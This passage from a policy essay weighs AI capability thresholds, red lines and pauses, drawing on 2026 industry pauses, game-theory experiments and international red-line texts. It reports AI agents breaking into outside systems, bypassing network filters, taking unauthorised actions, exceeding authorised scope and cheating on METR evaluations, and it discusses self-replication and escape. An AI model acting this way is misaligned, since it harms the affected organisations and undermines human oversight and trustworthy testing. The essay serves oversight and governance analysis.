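| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and possible Critical ability |
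| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Agents getting round restrictions or probing outside systems |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, and six weeks of early training | Precaution |

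Only the first decision followed from a capability threshold alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the second to both the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist presented the changes as part of a broader tightening. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause mattered. OpenAI might have treated the Astra result less seriously if its agents had not broken into Hugging Face the month before.

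Anthropic paused training after incidents it disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had given up its general duty to pause five months before the disclosure, but had stated in April that it remained free to pause.

News agencies disagreed about what prompted OpenAI's September pause in training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to agents' activities over the summer. Under either account, OpenAI paused because of an incident rather than a capability threshold.

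OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The test measured propensity rather than capability. A capability threshold might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical.

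Anthropic's November decisions fit none of these causes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused general releases so that safeguards could keep up. Dario Amodei said the training delay was proactive and not a response to a safety or security risk. Anthropic also began requiring a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait resembles a speed limit more than a tripwire, since it applies whatever the model can do.

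In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic had already planned in October to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would add rules about the speed of research to the rules about dangerous models.

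Six decisions are too few to show that incidents make companies stop and thresholds don't. Even if they were a random sample, one pause in six driven purely by a threshold would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 64%. They are also far from random, since all six came from two companies within four months and the summer's break-ins probably influenced most of them.

Counting pauses also makes thresholds look less useful than they are. When an if-then commitment works well, the company has its safeguards ready in time and doesn't need to pause. Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest success in this record, and they don't appear in the table. A threshold can also fail unnoticed if a company under pressure decides that its model is just below the line.

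A better reason to value tests and thresholds is that they can prompt a company to act before an incident. OpenAI restricted work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 after worrying test results, apparently before either model had caused a serious incident. Some pauses came only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If a company waited for an incident and self-sustaining agents escaped, pausing its own training might do nothing to stop them.

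Karnofsky's prediction has held so far, but only because he limited it to significant slowdowns. OpenAI held back work because of a threshold, but it released the model within a month. The other delays of known length ranged from two to about six weeks. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's highest security requirements might require a pause of years, and no company has yet had to decide whether to pause for that long.

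## What each view implies for red lines and if-then commitments

Pausing for years would be very expensive, so a company needs a strong reason to promise it, and the threshold view provides one. If agents above some level could sustain themselves and nobody could recall them, stopping just below that level would avoid most of the danger, while stopping just above it might be too late. On the continuum view, stopping at any particular level matters less, because a company can lower the risk at every level by restricting access, improving oversight or running fewer copies.

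### One line and a halt

Someone who expects a threshold would draw a line well below it and stop there until the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky would reserve such tripwires for severe dangers that are hard to guard against. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Quick and cheap safeguards don't need a tripwire, because a company can adopt them as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. Tomorrow it could start recording every command its agents run, for instance, but protecting a model's weights from foreign intelligence services might take years.

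Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. To test whether an agent could sustain itself, they might give it a small budget on a closely watched network and see whether it could pay for its own servers and keep them running for a month. If it succeeded, they could learn little more without a real escape. By Karnofsky's reasoning, the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has this ability and act on that assumption.

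A company could safely raise such a line if banks and cloud providers got better at spotting escaped agents, and would have to lower it if their detection got worse. This makes the line less simple than it looks, which weakens much of its appeal.

### Steps and limits on total risk

Someone who expects risk to rise smoothly would rather tighten safeguards gradually. Many company policies already do this to some extent. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these policies as a series of escalating red lines. Painter expected companies to find it harder to show that their models lacked dangerous abilities. They might then need other triggers, such as how much they use AI in their own research, or reports of incidents.

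Triggers can also cover access and oversight. A company might let an agent read a customer database under automatic monitoring, require a person's approval for any change, and give it an administrator's password only in a sealed test. These requirements take effect when somebody gives the agent more access, even if the model is the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want companies to pair a measure of the danger with a measure of the safeguards. For example, once agents could complete half of a set of replication tests, monitors might have to catch at least 99% of staged escape attempts.

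A more direct approach is to limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators must keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

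A limit on risk per hour would not be enough for AI agents, because companies can run so many of them. About 114,000 agents working around the clock would put in a billion hours a year. Even if each hour carried only the one-in-a-billion risk that aviation allows, we should expect about one catastrophic failure a year. A limit on total risk would force companies to make each hour safer as they added agents. Somebody would also have to divide the total allowed risk among companies, since ten companies that each kept to a 1% yearly limit would together have almost a 10% chance of at least one failure.

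Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds. A company might draw its lines for hacking and autonomy at very different levels of risk without noticing, whereas a limit in expected deaths or dollars would apply equally to both. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the thresholds.

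Companies are far from carrying out even that modest plan. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores are based on the written frameworks, so a company may do more in practice than its score suggests.

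### Why the match is not forced

People who are sure that risk jumps may still have good reason to prefer commitments that tighten in steps, because they don't know where the jump is. The lines experts have proposed range from a horizon of 20 hours to one of about 1,500, or about six doublings. These lines mark different events, but suppose the danger point could lie anywhere in that range, with an equal chance for each doubling. Each time a model's horizon doubled within the range, the chance that it had passed the danger point would rise by about 16 percentage points. Expected harm would therefore climb steadily, even though the actual harm would come all at once.

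Someone who believes risk rises smoothly may also want a sharp line, because people can check it. Outsiders can see whether a company released a model with a reported horizon of 41 hours, but they can't easily tell whether the company exercised good judgement. Another reason is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and limits fixed in advance make this harder, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic suggests that this problem is real.

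Rivals also need a limit they can agree on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would try to meet someone they couldn't communicate with. A majority chose Grand Central Station, because they expected the other person to think of it too. He later applied the idea to war and argued that enemies could keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", because they would keep disputing how much "some" allowed. By that reasoning, a 40-hour limit is weak. A company with a 42-hour model could propose raising it to 45, and rivals who agreed would have no obvious point at which to refuse further increases. A rule that no agent may copy itself without a person's approval is much easier to hold to.

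The value of a sharp rule also depends on how often people will use it. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules, which lawmakers spell out before people act, from standards, which courts spell out afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Companies release only a few leading models a year, each different from the last, but people give agents access to files and accounts millions of times. Kaplow's argument seems to favour fixed rules about access and case-by-case judgement about releases. Most if-then commitments do nearly the opposite, because they fix a line for models in advance.

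With a single line, a company may also owe nothing at 39 hours but have to halt at 41, which gives it a strong incentive to make training or testing choices that keep its model at 39. A misplaced line can also make the company halt needlessly or let it pass the danger point while following its own rules. Adding requirements in steps makes each of these problems less serious. However, a company that only ever takes the next small step may never find a reason to stop (the frog-boiling objection), so the top step still needs to require a halt.

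Companies may also move a red line when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, proposes that companies honour the commitments they might have written in 2020, for instance by pausing if an AI broke out of containment in a toy example. The post argues that they should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous. This would make it harder for companies to explain away each crossing. But people in 2020 had poor evidence about which signs mattered, and one of the post's triggers, "some degree of agentic capabilities", would cover much ordinary office software today.

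### Experiments on avoiding a danger point

If danger began at a clear natural threshold, rivals might hold back without any treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this idea in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, where 500 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge before buying chips.

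The threshold averaged 150 chips in all five versions of the game, but players had different information about where it lay.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

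In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, almost every group was certain to suffer it. An earlier experiment, by Barrett and Dannenberg in 2012, found that players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation suffered when players were unsure where the threshold was.

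A short calculation explains why cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip within that range reduces each player's chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so a selfish player will buy it only if

$$\frac{15}{w} > 0.95, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 15.8$$

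With a range of 100 chips, an extra chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if everyone bought more chips, but each player does better by letting the others pay.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether groups unsure of a threshold would cooperate more if they learned more about its location partway through. In the experiment, 240 people played a ten-round contribution game in groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 9 of 10 groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, 3 of 10 groups contributed $120. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 raised this to 7 of 10, while a vaguer warning raised it to 4. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with so few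 groups, even the increase from three to seven could be due to chance.

Uncertainty about a threshold may do less damage when holding back requires less sacrifice. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people. Uncertainty didn't reduce total contributions when the average threshold was half of a group's tokens, but it did when the average was three quarters.

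These results weaken the hope that fear of a threshold will be enough to restrain AI companies. The game became hopeless when the threshold could lie anywhere from 140 to 160, and proposed thresholds for AI differ 75-fold. However, the range that players could tolerate depended on what they stood to lose. If the loss had been €150, buying the expensive chips would have paid even with a range of 100 to 200. Company leaders who thought an escape would ruin them too could therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, even if they were very uncertain where the threshold lay. Leaders who doubted that a threshold existed would have no such reason, and the students never had to argue about whether there was one.

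Cooperation may be harder in AI than in the game for another reason. The players' chips are pooled, so one who gives more can make up for one who gives less, but a single company could release self-sustaining agents however careful its rivals were. On the other hand, only a few companies are near the frontier, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can inspect them. They could therefore do much more to hold each other to a promise than students playing one anonymous round for pocket money.

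Agreeing on a 40-hour line also wouldn't reveal where the danger begins. In the game, missing the threshold automatically cost every player €15, but a company that crossed an agreed line would suffer only if others punished it. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate, citing the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

The experiments still offer some support for talking about thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. They also describe an experiment in which an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final one. These findings are a reason to combine a red line with steps leading up to it.

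### What existing red lines forbid

Red lines can forbid an ability, an act or an outcome. An ability line can stop a model before it does anything wrong, but somebody has to test for the ability. An act line requires monitoring and does not restrict a capable model until it misbehaves. Anyone can tell when an outcome line, such as a large death toll, has been crossed, but by then the harm has happened. If the harm is irreversible, only ability lines apply early enough to prevent it. If most failures are recoverable, as the continuum view allows, people can also learn from forbidden acts and small accidents.

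Chinese and Western scientists issued the Beijing statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) announced a campaign for "do-not-cross" limits. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration (The News International, 2026). Stelling and colleagues summarise companies' legal duties under European and Californian rules. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on an understanding between the two presidents in November.

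| Text | What it rules out | Kind of line | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and help; AI that acts to gain undue power | Abilities and acts | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Leaves governments to choose | Open | Asks governments to provide it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Building systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown | Ability | None |
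| EU Code of Practice | Going ahead when risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Mainly levels of ability | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a safety framework, or breaking it | Procedure | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Trump–Xi understanding | AI launching major strikes on its own | Act | Unexplained |

The exact wording of a red line can decide whether developers have already crossed it. By early 2025, the Fudan team had shown that small models could copy their own files when told to. If the Beijing statement forbids the ability, developers had already crossed the line with models whose weights were public and could not be recalled. If it forbids only copying that no human approved, they had not crossed it, because the researchers had asked for the copies.

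The Global Call avoids this difficulty by not specifying any lines. According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggests possible ones, including autonomous replication, lethal autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. Leaving the lines unspecified probably made it easier for more than 200 prominent people to sign, but it left governments with the difficult task of specifying them.

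Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit for autonomy. The EU Code has companies define their own risk tiers, mostly by capability and with a safety margin. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to such harm. An agent that escaped but did little damage would therefore not be a catastrophe under the law, though someone who expects a threshold would find the escape alarming.

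Both regimes also rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. Under SB 53, a company that makes a precise promise risks a fine for breaking it, while one that says it "may consider" a pause risks very little. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most of the frameworks they studied, and noted that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Fines might therefore encourage vaguer commitments unless regulators require a minimum level of precision.

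The Global Call asked governments to agree on its limits by the end of 2026. By late November, they had held several meetings on AI safety but did not appear to have agreed on a red line for autonomy. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a joint text at a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron had called. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies committed to providing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations will have to cover loss of control, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

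Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a shared framework within a year. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the closing statement as a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in the year Guterres allowed.

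Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a more concrete proposal at the summit: a country that buys an AI system should have the right to switch it off. This safeguard applies to how a system is deployed and doesn't require agreement on where danger begins. It would help with an agent running on the seller's machines, but not with one that had moved elsewhere.

The Trump–Xi understanding is closer to what Schelling would expect rivals to settle on, because a rule of "never" can be applied without measuring an AI's ability. But it applies only to military decisions, and neither government has explained how it will work.

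### A line at 40 hours and an uncertain estimate

Suppose a company has promised to halt at a time horizon of 40 hours, and its new model gets the result METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Treating 16 hours as the central estimate is simplest, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

If the company acts on the central estimate, it carries on, because 16 hours is well below the 40-hour line. If the true horizon is 55 hours, the public bears most of the risk, although it had no say in the decision. This rule would also miss about half of the models with a true horizon of exactly 40 hours, because their estimates would fall below 40 about half the time.

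If the company acts on the upper bound, it halts, because 55 hours is above the 40-hour line. The upper bound is 3.4 times the central estimate, so in practice this rule lowers the line to a central estimate of about 12 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, the halt would come about seven months earlier. If the true horizon is 16 hours, the delay needlessly harms the company and its customers. The public may also lose if a less careful competitor takes the lead in the meantime.

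Graduated steps let the company respond to both possibilities. The table adds lines at 10 and 20 hours and assumes the uncertainty on each side of 16 hours follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows how much damage a safeguard must prevent, if the model is past the line, to be worth its cost.

| Line | Example of a safeguard | Chance the model is past the line | Damage prevented, as a multiple of cost |
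|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Automatic checks on every command | 93% | 1.1 |
| 20 hours | A person approves any new access | 36% | 2.8 |
| 40 hours | A halt | 7% | 14 |

The company would almost certainly want the automatic checks and probably the approvals too. Whether it should commit to the halt depends on what it thinks happens at 40 hours. If agents become impossible to recall at that point, the damage could easily be more than 14 times the cost of a delay, so a 7% chance would justify halting. If a 41-hour model is only slightly more dangerous than a 39-hour one, halting at 40 hours would prevent little harm that tighter access wouldn't also prevent, and the company should spend its money on the cheaper safeguards.

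The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. A rule with a 40-hour line therefore has to specify how to count cheating before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could choose whichever method kept its model below the line.

The rule also has to specify who must prove what. A company that may continue until somebody shows that its model is above 40 hours benefits from vague tests. If the company must instead show that the model is below 40 hours, uncertainty counts against it, so it has a reason to pay for longer tasks and more human testers. Better tests that brought the upper bound down to 1.5 times the central estimate would let it continue until the central estimate reached about 27 hours, instead of 12. At the recent pace, that difference is nearly five months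 of progress, which might well be worth more to the company than the tests would cost.
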